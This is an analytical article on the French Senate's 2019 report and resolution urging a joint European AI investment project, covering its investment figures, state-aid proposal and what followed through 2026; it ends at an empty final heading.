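# The French Senate's 2019 report on European AI strategy, "Intelligence artificielle : l'urgence d'une ambition européenne"

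## How the report came about and what it takes AI to be

*Intelligence artificielle : l'urgence d'une ambition européenne* ("Artificial intelligence: the urgent need for a European ambition") is a report on the European Union's AI strategy, published by the French Senate's European Affairs Committee on 31 January 2019. It is an information report (*rapport d'information*), which a French parliamentary committee writes to inform its chamber and which has no legal force. In it, Gattolin, Kern and colleagues (2019) argued that Europe was behind the United States and China in investment, data and talent, and that no European state could catch up alone. Their main demand was a joint European AI project that member states could subsidise despite the EU's general ban on state aid (public money that favours particular firms or sectors).

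The committee gave the work to four rapporteurs, the members who investigate a subject and draft the report on it. Each came from a different political group: André Gattolin from La République En Marche, President Emmanuel Macron's party; Claude Kern from the centrist Union centriste; Cyril Pellevat from the conservative Les Républicains; and Pierre Ouzoulias from the communist-led CRCE.

### The setting of 2018

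The committee created a working group on AI on 19 October 2017, when the EU had no strategy for the technology. That month the European Council, where the member states' heads of state and government meet, invited the European Commission to propose one. The senators therefore spent fifteen months following a policy that the Commission was still writing, and much of their report comments on it.

The French Parliament had already studied AI at length. De Ganay and Gillot wrote *Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée* (2017) for the joint science office of its two chambers, which adopted the text unanimously. Prime Minister Édouard Philippe then gave a mission on AI to Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of the lower house, whose report came out on 28 March 2018. The next day President Macron announced a national plan worth €1.5 billion over his five-year term,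 which would create a network of AI institutes and double the number of AI students. Public researchers would be able to spend half their time on private projects, up from a fifth. Villani presented his results to the joint science office in April, as the Assemblée nationale recorded. In November two ministers added a research strategy, with 40 new research chairs and a shortlist of four institutes in Grenoble, Nice, Paris and Toulouse.

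At European level, 25 countries signed a declaration of cooperation on AI on 10 April 2018, and the Commission published its strategy on 25 April. It has three pillars:

- **Industrial and technological capacity.** The Commission wanted more public and private investment, a network of research centres and an "AI-on-demand platform" to help potential users adopt the technology.
- **Economic and social change.** This covers basic digital skills for everyone, support for workers whose jobs are most at risk, and the training of specialists.
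- **An ethical and legal framework.** Among other things, the Commission wanted consumers to know whether they are dealing with a person or a machine.

To put the strategy into practice, the Commission presented the coordinated plan, a joint AI plan with the member states, on 7 December 2018 (the senators misdate it to 2019 in one place). Norway and Switzerland also helped draw it up, according to *L'intelligence artificielle pour l'Europe* by the think tank cep. The plan was meant to bring parallel national strategies together and get more out of the investment, and its drafters were to update it every year. The Commission wanted every member state to have a national strategy by mid-2019. It had also appointed a high-level expert group of 52 people to draft ethics guidelines and investment advice, but it presented the plan before the group had finished. Gattolin and colleagues attribute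 the haste to the need to release money in 2019.

The rapporteurs approved of nearly all this and disagreed with the Commission mostly about scale. They noted that the EU has no specific competence in AI, but argued that only common action could keep Europeans from depending on foreign technology and the models of society that come with it. The Senate had long complained that the EU was a "colony of the digital world", and the rapporteurs did not want it to become a colony of AI as well.

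### Hearings and vote

The list of hearings has nineteen names, including Villani; Isabelle Falque-Pierrotin, then president of the data-protection authority CNIL; Bruno Sportisse, head of the computer-science institute Inria; and Jean-Gabriel Ganascia and Raja Chatila of the national research centre CNRS. Khalil Rouhana, deputy head of the European Commission's digital department, DG Connect, gave the Commission's view. The rapporteurs also heard from the chip-maker STMicroelectronics, the telecoms operator Orange, the start-up Prophesee and the consultancy Roland Berger, whose chief executive, Charles-Édouard Bouée, markedly influenced the final text. They were still hearing witnesses on the eve of the vote, when an economist from the government think tank France Stratégie described the use of AI in health systems.

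The witnesses were well informed but rather closely connected. Several also sat on the Commission's high-level expert group, and Nozha Boujemaa of Inria led its work on trustworthy AI, so the senators learned about the EU's ethics guidelines from people who were writing them. The list includes no American or Chinese technology company, so the rapporteurs relied on second-hand accounts of those companies for a good part of their argument.

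Gattolin and Pellevat presented the report to the committee on 31 January 2019. Members differed over whether Europe's ethical rules would help or hinder its industry, but the vote was unanimous. It produced three texts:

- the information report, no. 279, for the Senate and the public;
- a proposed European resolution, no. 280, for the French government. A European resolution is a non-binding text under Article 88-4 of the Constitution, by which a chamber tells the government what position to defend in the EU;
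- a political opinion (*avis politique*) with the same content, which the committee sends directly to the European Commission.

The Commission should reply to a political opinion within three months. Bizet (2020), in *Le suivi des résolutions européennes, des avis motivés et des avis politiques*, counted 19 such opinions in the parliamentary year 2018–19. The Commission answered every one, nine of them on time.

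The committee uses European resolutions fairly selectively. In the same year, it received 891 European texts, examined 327 and adopted 15 proposed resolutions, according to a leaflet from the Sénat (2020). Such resolutions usually aim to influence a draft EU law while ministers negotiate it. In this case there was no draft law, and the senators were responding to Commission communications, which set out policy but are not binding. This limited what the French government could do with the resolution.

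### Resolution no. 76

Gattolin, Kern and colleagues (2019) submitted their *Proposition de résolution européenne sur les investissements dans l'intelligence artificielle en Europe* to the Senate's Economic Affairs Committee, which had to approve it before it could become the position of the whole chamber. It became the Senate's position on 8 March 2019 as resolution no. 76, *Résolution européenne sur les investissements dans l'intelligence artificielle en Europe* (Sénat, 2019). The resolution differs little from the proposal. It changes "Union" to "Union européenne" in the sentence on data and corrects a missing circumflex and a capital letter.

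The Economic Affairs Committee most likely never discussed the AI resolution. Bizet lists the resolutions of that year on which a standing committee wrote its own report and those that the full Senate debated, and the AI resolution is in neither group. It passed under the same two paragraphs of the Senate's rules as two proposals on EU funding programmes in January 2019. According to the official notice on those proposals, the Sénat's *Résolutions européennes* (2019), the committees concerned were deemed to have adopted the texts, and senators then had three clear days to request a debate in the full chamber. If the AI resolution took the same route, only the members of the European Affairs Committee discussed it, on 31 January.

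In the resolution the Senate:

- supports EU ethics guidelines, as the high-level expert group defines them, for an AI built on trust and transparency;
- supports European data spaces, which are shared arrangements for using data across the EU, and "reasoned" data sharing;
- wants more training in digital technology and AI, for more people;
- welcomes the coordinated plan, but considers that investment must rise sharply if the EU is to rival the United States and China;
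- backs a common research programme for companies, laboratories and universities as a first step;
- calls for an "important project of common European interest" (IPCEI) for AI, a project of several member states for which the Commission may authorise state aid;
- asks the government to defend all this in EU negotiations.

The Senate also regrets, "once again", that Europe has no real industrial policy. The resolution specifies no sum of money and no deadline. The report had called for the IPCEI to come quickly and suggested fields for it, including health, connected transport and cybersecurity, but the resolution leaves all of this out. Ouzoulias, one of its four signatories, said in committee that the text seemed balanced, which in the Senate means consensual. That helps explain the unanimous vote, but it also makes the resolution a loose standard for judging later events, since a government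 could satisfy most of it by continuing what the Commission had already begun.

### What the rapporteurs took AI to be

Villani had called the search for a clear definition of AI illusory. The rapporteurs agreed and preferred to describe the technology by its features and effects. Their working definition was "the study of methods that allow computers to behave intelligently", which they attributed to a professor they call Stuart Berkeley, apparently Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. They focused on the fact that computers were taking on cognitive tasks that people had traditionally done. They saw AI more as an extension of human intelligence than as an independent form of it, and quoted Bouée's preferred term, "augmented human intelligence".

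In their account AI is an old technology that has become powerful because its three foundations have advanced:

- **Data.** In machine learning, developers give a program examples and train it to detect patterns in them. Deep learning, the method behind the victory of Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo over the best Go players in 2016, needs very large quantities of examples, and digital services now collect them.
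- **Computing power.** Supercomputers of the time performed millions of billions of operations per second. The rapporteurs expected billions of billions within ten years, a thousandfold increase.
- **Algorithms.** These are sets of rules for dealing with a problem in a finite number of operations. Since one can put almost any kind of problem in this form, the rapporteurs considered AI's potential nearly unlimited.

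The report traces today's systems to the formal neural networks of the 1940s and 1950s, which is fair, but it partly credits these networks to Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking, which did not use them. Its scheme of three foundations for AI is sound and explains much of the policy later in the report: data spaces for the first foundation, European supercomputers for the second, and better conditions for researchers for the third.

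The rapporteurs then divided AI into two kinds. Specialised AI uses human-designed algorithms for increasingly complex tasks in defined fields, and was already part of daily life. General AI would solve a large number of problems on its own and take decisions in place of humans. They wrote that this second kind was still fiction, although it was the source of most public fears. They blamed these fears on films and novels, from *Frankenstein* to *The Terminator*, and on an old European worry about creatures escaping their creators. Ganascia and other researchers had told them that such images could keep people from asking the real ethical questions.

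One of these images was the end of work. The rapporteurs called the replacement of people by machines more fantasy than observed reality. They expected AI to destroy some jobs, create others and change the rest, and said people would have to learn to work with the new machines. They drew on a France Stratégie study of transport, banking and health, and concluded that the old belief that AI would affect only manual jobs no longer held. Their claim about replacement described what had been observed by 2019. It is much weaker as a forecast, because a study of three sectors before the technology had spread could not show its eventual effect on jobs.

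The report's view of autonomous weapons relies on Ganascia's argument that armies run on orders, hierarchy and obedience, so there can no more be an autonomous weapon than an autonomous soldier. This is a reason a general might not want such a weapon, but it does not show that nobody can or will build one.

The rapporteurs followed Bouée, who described computing as a series of waves. The personal computer and its software enriched IBM and Microsoft. Mobile telephony produced European champions in Nokia and Ericsson, until the smartphone displaced them. Bouée expected the next wave to be embedded, portable and personal AI. The rapporteurs therefore asked readers to picture AI as ever better components in everyday objects and industrial equipment, rather than as a humanoid robot or an enormous machine. Their example was the microcontroller, a cheap, low-power processor with its own memory that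 can run a small AI on the spot. The example came from the head of STMicroelectronics France, whose company was the world's second-largest producer of microcontrollers. The idea had an obvious appeal for senators who wanted Europe to catch up. Gattolin told the committee that the leaders of one revolution often prepare for the next with the wrong solutions. If so, the American lead in data and large computers might matter less than it seemed.

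By late 2026, the report's division of AI into specialised systems and fiction no longer holds. A single general-purpose model can write software, translate, interpret images and work through long tasks with little supervision. The largest of these models run in data centres, on the kind of enormous machine that the rapporteurs told readers not to picture. The report's three foundations have held up much better, since developers obtained these models from more data, more computing power and better algorithms. Small AI in devices does exist, but it was not the main development. It is less clear whether the report was right about work. At a hearing of Parliament's science office in the 2025–26 session, recorded by the Assemblée nationale, the opening speaker called the advances "extraordinary" and mentioned threats to the future of certain occupations. That is more than the rapporteurs expected,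 but much less than the end of work. A Sénat report from the same session describes AI in companies as a major economic revolution, as the rapporteurs had predicted. The change in outlook is clearest in the Sénat's *Proposition de résolution européenne visant à ériger l'alignement des intelligences artificielles*, also from 2025–26, which would make alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend, a strategic objective for Europe. In 2019 the rapporteurs had treated the machine that escapes its maker as a subject for novels and cinema.

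## Europe's lag in investment and talent, then and now

The rapporteurs' main evidence that Europe was behind is the consultancy McKinsey's estimate of private investment in AI in 2016. McKinsey gave a range for each of three regions, and the midpoints and multiples below are calculated from those ranges.

| Region | Private AI investment in 2016 (€ billion) | Midpoint | Multiple of Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
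| Europe | 2.4–3.2 | 2.8 | 1 |
| Asia | 6.5–9.7 | 8.1 | 2.9 |
| North America | 12.1–18.6 | 15.35 | 5.5 |

Gattolin and colleagues wrote that the study "demonstrates" Europe's lag, and Pellevat repeated the figures when another senator asked about funding. The same figures appear in the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018), the communication that launched the EU strategy, and the rapporteurs most likely took them from there.

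The estimate is good evidence that Europe came third. The low and high figures for each region imply that North Americans invested between 3.8 and 7.8 times as much as Europeans, so the size of the gap is much less certain than its existence. The estimate covers a single year, so one cannot tell from it whether Europe was catching up. It also leaves out public money, which matters a great deal in China, and groups China with Japan and South Korea. One cannot tell from it why Europeans invested less, either. They may have lacked capital or had fewer projects worth funding, and a subsidy would help more in the first case.

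The report's other figures on the United States are less reliable. The rapporteurs wrote, without giving a source, that the country attracted 71% of AI investment in 2016. This does not fit McKinsey's ranges, which give all of North America 58% of the three regions' total at their midpoints and 68% at most. They also cited Amazon's $16 billion research budget, which covers more than AI. They wrote that Silicon Valley had 12,000 to 15,000 start-ups specialising in AI, but this figure probably includes start-ups of every kind. In 2025, after years of much faster growth, investors funded 1,953 new AI companies in the whole United States, according to Fortune (2026).

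Europe lagged more in funding than in science. The European Commission counted 32 European institutions among the world's 100 most cited in AI research, compared with 30 American and 15 Chinese ones. But the US government spent about €970 million on unclassified AI research in 2016 alone, while the EU's research programme spent €1.1 billion over the four years from 2014 to 2017, in addition to member states' own funding.

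### China's billions and two lost companies

The rapporteurs cited announced Chinese investments of €22 billion by 2020 and up to €59 billion by 2025, far more than anything planned in Europe. These figures are probably not investments but targets from the Chinese government's plan of July 2017. The plan aimed for a core AI industry worth 150 billion yuan in 2020 and 400 billion in 2025, or about $22 billion and $59 billion at the exchange rate of the time. The rapporteurs, or whoever supplied the figures, seem to have mistaken the industry's output for spending on AI, and dollars for euros. The Commission was more careful and wrote only of "massive investments".

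The rapporteurs saw two weaknesses in China's position: its dependence on the United States for the most powerful processors and its shortage of specialists. Françoise Soulié-Fogelman, who spoke to them for the France IA initiative, said that China was catching up in talent. It had opened a large university in Tianjin and could now match the salaries Chinese researchers earned in Silicon Valley.

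The report attributes Europe's loss of two leading companies in 2016 to a lack of capital. Google bought the British AI company DeepMind for $500 million, and the Chinese appliance maker Midea bought the German robot maker Kuka for $4.5 billion. The date is correct for Kuka, but Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. The rapporteurs may have confused the sale with AlphaGo's victory two years later.

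The diagnosis also fits DeepMind better than Kuka. DeepMind was a young company with expensive research and little revenue, while Kuka was an established manufacturer whose main shareholders accepted a high offer. More venture capital would not have kept Kuka in European hands, though tighter control of foreign investment might have. The rapporteurs noted that the sale led the German authorities to examine that issue. In 2018 the Commission still listed Kuka among the robot makers that showed Europe's industrial strength.

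### The €20 billion target

To address the investment gap, the Commission planned to use a small amount of EU money to attract much more from others. It would spend €1.5 billion from its research programme, Horizon 2020, between 2018 and 2020, an increase of about 70%. Existing partnerships with industry, in fields such as robotics and big data, would add €2.5 billion. If member states and other companies made similar efforts, investment would reach about €7 billion a year, for a total of more than €20 billion by the end of 2020. After that, the Commission wanted more than €20 billion a year for a decade.

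EU money therefore made up 7.5% of the first target, and some €16 billion had to come from governments and companies that the Commission could not direct. The Commission estimated that the EU's public and private sectors had invested €4–5 billion in AI research and development in 2017. Three more years at that level would have brought €12–15 billion, so the first target required an increase of only a third to two thirds. The later, yearly target was much harder, at four to five times the 2017 level. The 2017 estimate is rough, because the Commission assumed that governments and companies spent a similar share of their information technology research budgets on AI as it did, around 13%.

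Anyone who takes these sums from the Senate report should check them against the communication, because the rapporteurs made several slips:

- **The target.** In one place €20 billion is a yearly sum to reach by 2020, and in two others it is a total by 2020. The communication supports the total. The mistake may not be the senators' own, since a factsheet from the European Commission also has "€20 billion per year by the end of 2020".
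- **The starting point.** The report puts investment in 2017 at "5 millions", when the Commission's estimate was €4–5 billion. Taken literally, the Commission would have wanted a 4,000-fold increase.
- **The programme.** The report once attributes the €1.5 billion to Horizon Europe, which began only in 2021.

The rapporteurs called the plan ambitious, but several witnesses feared that the Commission would spread its money too thinly in order to satisfy every country. The rapporteurs themselves asked whether a policy centred on research would mainly benefit large foreign companies, which could buy almost any promising firm after European taxpayers had paid for its early work. The Commission proposed a fund to help AI start-ups grow while staying independent. The rapporteurs doubted that all this would be enough, so they also asked for a joint state-aid project.

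### Researchers and engineers

Europe also lagged in talent. The rapporteurs wrote that American companies were attracting the world's best specialists and that, according to the Commission, 240,000 Europeans worked in Silicon Valley in 2017. That figure appears in a passage about AI research but covers Europeans in every kind of job, so it does not measure the loss of AI researchers.

Their figure of more than 600,000 unfilled posts for digital experts in the EU has the same problem, because most digital experts do not work on AI. It is also hard to reconcile with the communication, where the Commission counted at least 350,000 vacancies for IT professionals only nine months earlier. The two counts probably use different definitions.

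The argument about France is more specific and more convincing. Witnesses repeatedly raised the problem of scale. France trained excellent AI researchers, whose quality had persuaded Facebook, Google, Samsung, Fujitsu and IBM to open laboratories in the country, but many of them left. France also trained too few engineers and computer scientists to spread the technology through the economy, a shortage that a policy aimed only at star researchers would not fix.

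The rapporteurs endorsed President Macron's national plan as a remedy. It allocated €700 million of its €1.5 billion to research. They considered the choice of four sites sensible, and expected the half-time rule for public researchers to strengthen ties with industry and lead to new companies. They called the doubling of AI students "laudable and attainable", but did not say how many students there were or how many the country needed.

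They also wanted partnerships with Germany, which had just set aside €3 billion for AI up to 2025 and planned 100 new professorships. In committee, Pellevat added that the public investment bank Bpifrance would offer €775 million by 2023 to companies whose technology takes a long time to develop.

The half-time rule could keep researchers who would otherwise resign from public institutes, but their private employer could just as well be Google's laboratory in Paris as a French start-up. The rapporteurs did not discuss this difficulty. They also did not report how many researchers had used the existing allowance of a fifth of their time, which would have been the best guide to whether a larger one would matter.

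### Whether Europe met the target

The fullest estimate comes from the Commission's own Joint Research Centre. Evas, Sipinen and colleagues (2022), in *AI Watch*, put AI investment in the 27 member states at €12.7–16 billion in 2020. Working back from that figure with their growth rates gives a total of roughly €31–37 billion for 2018–2020, so by this estimate the EU easily passed its first target.

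However, the researchers counted much more than the Commission had in 2018. They took spending across the whole economy on research, software, equipment, salaries, training and brands, then assigned part of each to AI. For computer equipment and software, they used AI's share of information-technology patents worldwide, 1.31%. Skills, mainly the pay of computer specialists and university teachers, make up about a third of the result. This is a reasonable way to study a technology that affects the whole economy, but the original target was based on a narrower measure.

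Research and development spending alone, however, came to about €4.8 billion in 2020 and €3.9 billion in 2019, by the higher of the two estimates of Evas and colleagues. Unless spending was far higher in 2018 than in 2019, the three-year total was below €13 billion, well short of €20 billion. The 2020 figure is also within the €4–5 billion that the Commission had estimated for 2017. Different methods and the United Kingdom's departure from the EU after 2017 account for part of the difference, but the comparison shows no sign of the sharp rise that the Commission wanted.

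The estimates also vary between editions. An earlier edition, the Joint Research Centre's *AI Watch*, estimated 2019 investment at €7.9–9 billion. The later figures imply about €10.6–12.5 billion for the same year, over a third more.

This uncertainty helps explain why press reports disagreed about the result. Belga News Agency's *EU lags behind leading nations in AI investments* says the EU met its target for 2018–2020, while The Brussels Times' *EU is lagging behind US and China in investments in artificial intelligence* says actual investment was "much less" than the targets. Both can be right if Belga meant the three-year total and The Brussels Times meant the yearly target of €20 billion, of which the EU reached 64–80% in 2020.

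### The auditors' findings

Both articles covered special report 08/2024 by the European Court of Auditors, which checks how the EU spends its money. The auditors found that the EU had done little to speed up investment in AI and that its targets were vague and out of date. Nobody had settled how much each member state should contribute, and the Commission had no proper system for monitoring the results.

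The auditors also noted that the gap in AI investment between the United States and the EU more than doubled between 2018 and 2020, to over €10 billion. Europe's relative position, however, barely changed. In the comparison by Evas and colleagues, which leaves out most spending on skills, investment more than doubled on both sides, and the United States went from investing 1.9 times as much as the EU to 2.0 times as much.

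The audit's details are more damaging because they concern money the Commission controlled. According to Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024), the Commission spent nearly all of the promised €1.5 billion in 2018–2020, but fell €600 million short of its €2 billion target for the next two years because Horizon Europe started late. The EU paid for three separate, uncoordinated projects to classify AI technologies. AI spending in Horizon 2020 produced an average of 0.65 patent applications per €10 million, against 0.87 for the programme as a whole. One project on the cybersecurity of autonomous cars expanded its plan for using its results from eight pages to 117, but commercialised none of them. The audit largely confirmed the warnings about scattered funding that witnesses had given the senators.

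The European Commission (2024) disputed some of this, saying it had committed over €3 billion to AI in 2021–22. It reached that figure by tagging AI work in every part of Horizon Europe and adding the Digital Europe programme, so the dispute is again about what counts as AI. The Commission agreed to update its investment targets, but Science|Business reported that it refused to create a better system for tracking AI funding, saying this would cost too much. Any new target will therefore be as hard to check as the old one.

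The auditors also found that the start-up fund had remained small, with only modest EU capital for AI companies up to 2022. The Commission replied that its European Innovation Council had since increased its support, to more than €440 million in grants and proposed investments over 2021–23.

### From €20 billion to €200 billion

In January 2024 the Commission presented a package worth about €4 billion up to 2027, mostly for generative AI. Just over half, €2.1 billion, was for "AI factories" built around the EU's public supercomputers. The senators had praised EuroHPC, the joint undertaking that buys these machines, as an important step.

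A much larger plan followed in February 2025, when Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced InvestAI at a summit in Paris. It was supposed to mobilise €200 billion, including €20 billion for AI gigafactories, which are data centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each for training the largest models. By June 2025 the Commission had received 76 expressions of interest, for sites in 16 member states. These show demand for public support but are not binding commitments to build.

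InvestAI is ten times the size of the 2018 target and also relies on private investment. The Commission counted on private investors for three quarters of the money, so the plan depends on whether they choose to invest.

### Investment and researchers by 2026

Private investment in AI in the United States reached $285.9 billion in 2025, more than 23 times China's $12.4 billion, according to Stanford University's AI Index, as reported by Fortune. That one year of American investment exceeds the whole of InvestAI.

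Even this figure is incomplete, because Our World in Data's *Private investment in AI by region* (2026) covers only privately held companies that have raised more than $1.5 million. It excludes listed companies' internal spending, and Google alone spent more than $150 billion on capital investment in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). McKinsey's estimate for 2016 included the internal spending of large technology companies, so the 2025 figures are not directly comparable with it.

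Later investment figures clearly support the rapporteurs' view that Europe trails the United States, but are less clear on whether it also trails China. In 2023 the EU attracted €8 billion of venture capital for AI, against €18 billion in China and €55 billion in the United States, according to OECD figures cited by Science|Business. Science|Business' *State of AI 2025* (2025) uses a broader measure of private investment and puts the EU ahead of China but still far behind the United States. Private investment probably understates China's effort, since the state plays a larger part there.

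Public spending does not make up the difference. Stanford HAI found about $3.7 billion in European public contracts for AI between 2013 and 2024, including $1.6 billion from the United Kingdom and $320 million from France. The American total for the same period was $20.4 billion, but this includes grants as well as contracts, so the real gap is smaller.

The movement of researchers has changed sharply since the Senate's report. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States fell by 89% between 2017 and 2025, and by 80% in the last year alone, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*. The United States still has more AI talent than any other country, and more researchers arrive than leave. The figure covers arrivals from all countries, so it does not show that Europe is keeping its specialists. Figures from the Stanford HAI index, published by ThePrint,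 show that Germany still lost more AI talent than it gained in 2025, though on a much smaller scale than India or Canada.

Three French researchers who had worked for Google DeepMind and Meta's Paris laboratory founded the AI company Mistral in 2023. It offers what Science|Business called a competitive alternative to the leading American and Chinese language models. One company is limited evidence on the senators' argument, but it suggests that the foreign laboratories, while draining France of researchers, also gave some of them experience with very large models that few French employers could have offered at the time.

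## A joint state-aid project for AI, the report's main demand

Gattolin and colleagues found the Commission's research plans coherent but insufficient. The Commission wanted a new partnership between companies and public laboratories, modelled on two existing ones for robotics and big data. Industry provided €3.2 billion of the €4.4 billion invested in those two. The Commission also wanted a network of centres of excellence to test AI in real conditions, such as in driverless vehicles and farming. These centres could draw on €1.5 billion from the future Digital Europe programme.

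The witnesses feared that money would be scattered, and a network of centres makes that likely because most governments would want one of their own. The rapporteurs worried about buy-outs because they believed the large American technology groups bought innovative AI companies almost systematically, partly to stifle competition. If they were right, European research money might only raise the price of companies that Europeans would then sell.

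The rapporteurs therefore called for an IPCEI for AI. It would increase investment and concentrate it on a few fields that mattered to Europeans. This is a reasonable way to address scattered funding, but it would do less to prevent buy-outs, because the owners of a subsidised company can still sell it. Governments could make their grants conditional on the company staying in Europe, but the rapporteurs did not propose this.

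### The complaint about competition policy

The Senate had long complained that EU competition policy prevents the creation of "European champions", companies large enough to compete worldwide. According to the rapporteurs, the policy blocks such companies because they would dominate the European market, even when their main rivals are outside Europe. They considered this focus on the single market outdated in an open, digital economy. They also objected that the policy stops member states from helping chosen companies or sectors, and therefore from having an industrial policy.

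Merger control lets the Commission stop companies from merging, while the state-aid rules limit what governments may pay them. An IPCEI is an exception only to the state-aid rules, so it would not have helped two European companies to merge.

In another opinion, the same committee had asked the Commission to let the train makers Siemens and Alstom merge. The Commission prohibited the merger six days after the committee adopted the AI report, and defended merger control in its reply to the opinion. Bizet recounts that the Commission said the merger would have left railway operators with less choice in signalling and very fast trains, and that it had taken Chinese competitors into account. Customers, competitors and trade unions had complained about the plan. The Commission also argued that competition makes European companies stronger. It had authorised more than 3,000 mergers in ten years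 and prohibited seven, and had allowed Peugeot to buy Opel and Nokia to buy Alcatel-Lucent.

The figure of seven probably understates the effect of the rules, since companies may drop a merger they expect the Commission to refuse. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the policy prevents champions from forming, and the rapporteurs did not name any European AI merger that the Commission had blocked. Stricter merger control might even have served their aims better. The Commission told the senators it was examining how large companies buy small innovators to remove them from the market, which is close to what the rapporteurs feared in AI.

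There is also a good case for the ban on state aid. Without it, companies could get governments to bid against each other, and the richest states would usually win. Few could match Germany's €3 billion for AI. A subsidised company may also take customers from a better one in a neighbouring country. An IPCEI reduces these risks by requiring governments to act together and justify the aid, but the risks remain because most of the money still comes from national budgets.

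### How an IPCEI works

Article 107(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans aid from a state or from state resources that favours certain companies or products, distorts or threatens to distort competition, and affects trade between member states. Under Article 107(3)(b), however, the Commission may accept aid for an important project of common European interest. Governments had made little use of this exception for industry, and Bizet, who chaired the committee, thanked the rapporteurs for having "exhumed" it.

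In a communication of 20 June 2014, the Commission explained how it would decide. A project had to meet three eligibility criteria to count as an IPCEI:

- It must be a single project, or a group of projects within one structure, with clearly defined aims and terms.
- It must serve a common European interest. This means contributing to an EU objective in a concrete and identifiable way, with a notable effect on the EU's competitiveness. Several member states must take part, and the benefits must reach a significant part of the EU. A research project must also be highly innovative and lead to a new product or service.
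- It must be important, either because it is very large or because it carries a very high technological or financial risk.

The aid itself then had to meet three compatibility criteria:

- It must be necessary and proportionate. Governments may not pay for what a company would have done anyway, or cover normal business risk.
- It must be the right instrument, and its benefits must outweigh the harm to competition. If a government can reach the same result by other means, it must give up the aid.
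- It must be transparent. Governments have to publish the recipient, amount, form and date of the aid online.

To show that aid is necessary, a government describes what the company would do without it (the counterfactual scenario). Suppose a project costs €100 million and the company expects to earn €80 million from it in today's money. The company would not go ahead alone, and aid of up to €20 million would close the gap. If it expected to earn €110 million, it would need no aid. The Commission may also consider subsidies to competitors outside the EU, and the rapporteurs pointed out that the United States and China were subsidising AI.

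The governments must notify the Commission, jointly if possible, before they pay anything. Once the Commission has approved the project, they report regularly on its progress, and an evaluation follows when it ends.

It is therefore up to the member states to start such a project, and the Commission's role is mainly to authorise it. The Senate's resolution asked for governments willing to pay rather than for new law, since the senators noted that the single market's rules already offered solutions. This suited members such as André Reichardt, who wanted to move quickly with willing countries, although he recognised that this meant a multi-speed Europe.

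### Health, public services, mobility and cybersecurity

The rapporteurs suggested four fields for the project: health, democracy and public services, connected mobility, and cybersecurity. They wrote that innovation in key areas of AI fully met the requirements for an IPCEI, but they did not test the four fields against those requirements.

Democracy and public services would probably have been the hardest to justify. Governments are the main customers for such systems and can simply buy them, so a subsidy is rarely the right instrument. The benefits might also not extend far beyond one country, because a program written for the French tax office follows French law and works in French. It would also be difficult to show that such systems make European industry more competitive.

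The case for common interest is much stronger for connected mobility. The rapporteurs called driverless vehicles a major issue for both the French and German car industries, and cars cross borders. Necessity would have been harder to prove, because large carmakers had strong commercial reasons to develop the technology. Their governments would have needed to show which projects the companies would otherwise have abandoned.

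The argument for aid is stronger in health. The Commission planned to support a shared database of anonymised medical images, donated by patients, to improve the diagnosis and treatment of cancer. Many hospitals and companies could use it, but none would have much reason to pay for all of it. The main obstacle would be that each country runs its own health system and keeps its own records.

In cybersecurity, protection developed in one country can benefit many others, which fits the idea of a common interest. But governments are reluctant to share what they know about their own weaknesses. Senator Joëlle Garriaud-Maylam told the committee that the general in charge of French cyber defence regretted the lack of European cooperation, even between France and Germany.

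Putting all four fields into one project would also have been a problem, because cancer images and driverless cars have little in common beyond the technology. The states could have built the project around shared infrastructure, such as computing power or data, or notified several smaller projects, though it would have been harder for each of those to qualify as important by size.

### The microelectronics model

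The rapporteurs modelled their proposal on the microelectronics project that the Commission had authorised on 18 December 2018, six weeks before their report. That project combined €1.75 billion of public support with an expected €6 billion of private investment, and its French part was called Nano 2022. According to the rapporteurs, it succeeded partly because the Commission already counted microelectronics among six "key enabling technologies" for future industry. AI was not one of the six, so its supporters would have had to do more to make the case themselves.

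A single IPCEI could have made a real difference in one or two fields of AI, but it could not have closed the investment gap that the rapporteurs used to justify it. At the midpoints of McKinsey's estimates for 2016, companies in North America invested €12.55 billion a year more in AI than those in Europe. An AI project as large as the microelectronics IPCEI, at €7.75 billion in total, would have equalled about seven months of that gap, and the public money alone about seven weeks. Governments and companies would also have spent the money over several years.

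### What the government and the Commission answered

In his Senate report of 7 February 2020, Bizet counted the AI resolution among the seven, out of 15, that the government and EU institutions had followed completely or almost completely. His detailed account is more cautious, describing the subject as still at an exploratory stage and the results as positive "for now".

The evidence does not support the high mark, at least for the main demand. Bizet cited the conclusions of the EU's Competitiveness Council, where national ministers welcomed the coordinated plan on 18 February 2019, but the resolution became final only on 8 March. Ministers could have known of the committee's proposal, which dates from 31 January, but France's position in those talks shows that it agreed with the senators more than that they influenced it.

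French negotiators had supported data pooling, keeping talent in Europe, trust in algorithms and ethical principles that would not lead to blanket bans. They also wanted European leaders in AI, which raised the question of adapting competition law. Bizet did not list an IPCEI among their positions. The Sénat's leaflet on the follow-up also mentions data, talent and European leaders, but not the IPCEI.

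At a hearing on 23 January 2020, Claude Kern asked Amélie de Montchalin, the minister for European affairs, whether the government was supporting the request for an IPCEI among its European partners. She said the government shared the Senate's position and that AI was a major priority, at the same level as climate, but added that "it is not a matter of paying state aid". She said the aim was to commit public and private resources to a shared ambition, as seven countries and 17 companies had done for batteries. "We are currently thinking about it," she said.

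De Montchalin made no commitment and did not say when France would propose a project or with whom. Her example also contradicts her point about state aid, because the battery project was itself an IPCEI, for which the Commission had authorised up to €3.2 billion of aid in December 2019. She may have meant that subsidies were not an end in themselves, but state aid was what the Senate had asked for.

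The Commission's reply to the committee's political opinion was just as vague. Bizet called it "almost non-existent" because it did not address data spaces, training, investment or cooperation between companies and universities. The only specific demand it mentioned was the IPCEI, of which the Commission took "good note" and which it promised to consider when consulting the member states on the next steps of the AI strategy. The Commission could hardly have promised more, since the member states had not yet proposed a project, but it could have explained to the senators how AI might meet the criteria.

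The Commission was a little more helpful in its reply to an opinion on Horizon Europe. It had begun to evaluate the state-aid rules in early 2019 and planned to make some research aid easier to grant through the general block exemption regulation, which lists aid that governments may give without prior approval. This would help ordinary research projects but would not replace a large joint one.

### New criteria and a cloud project

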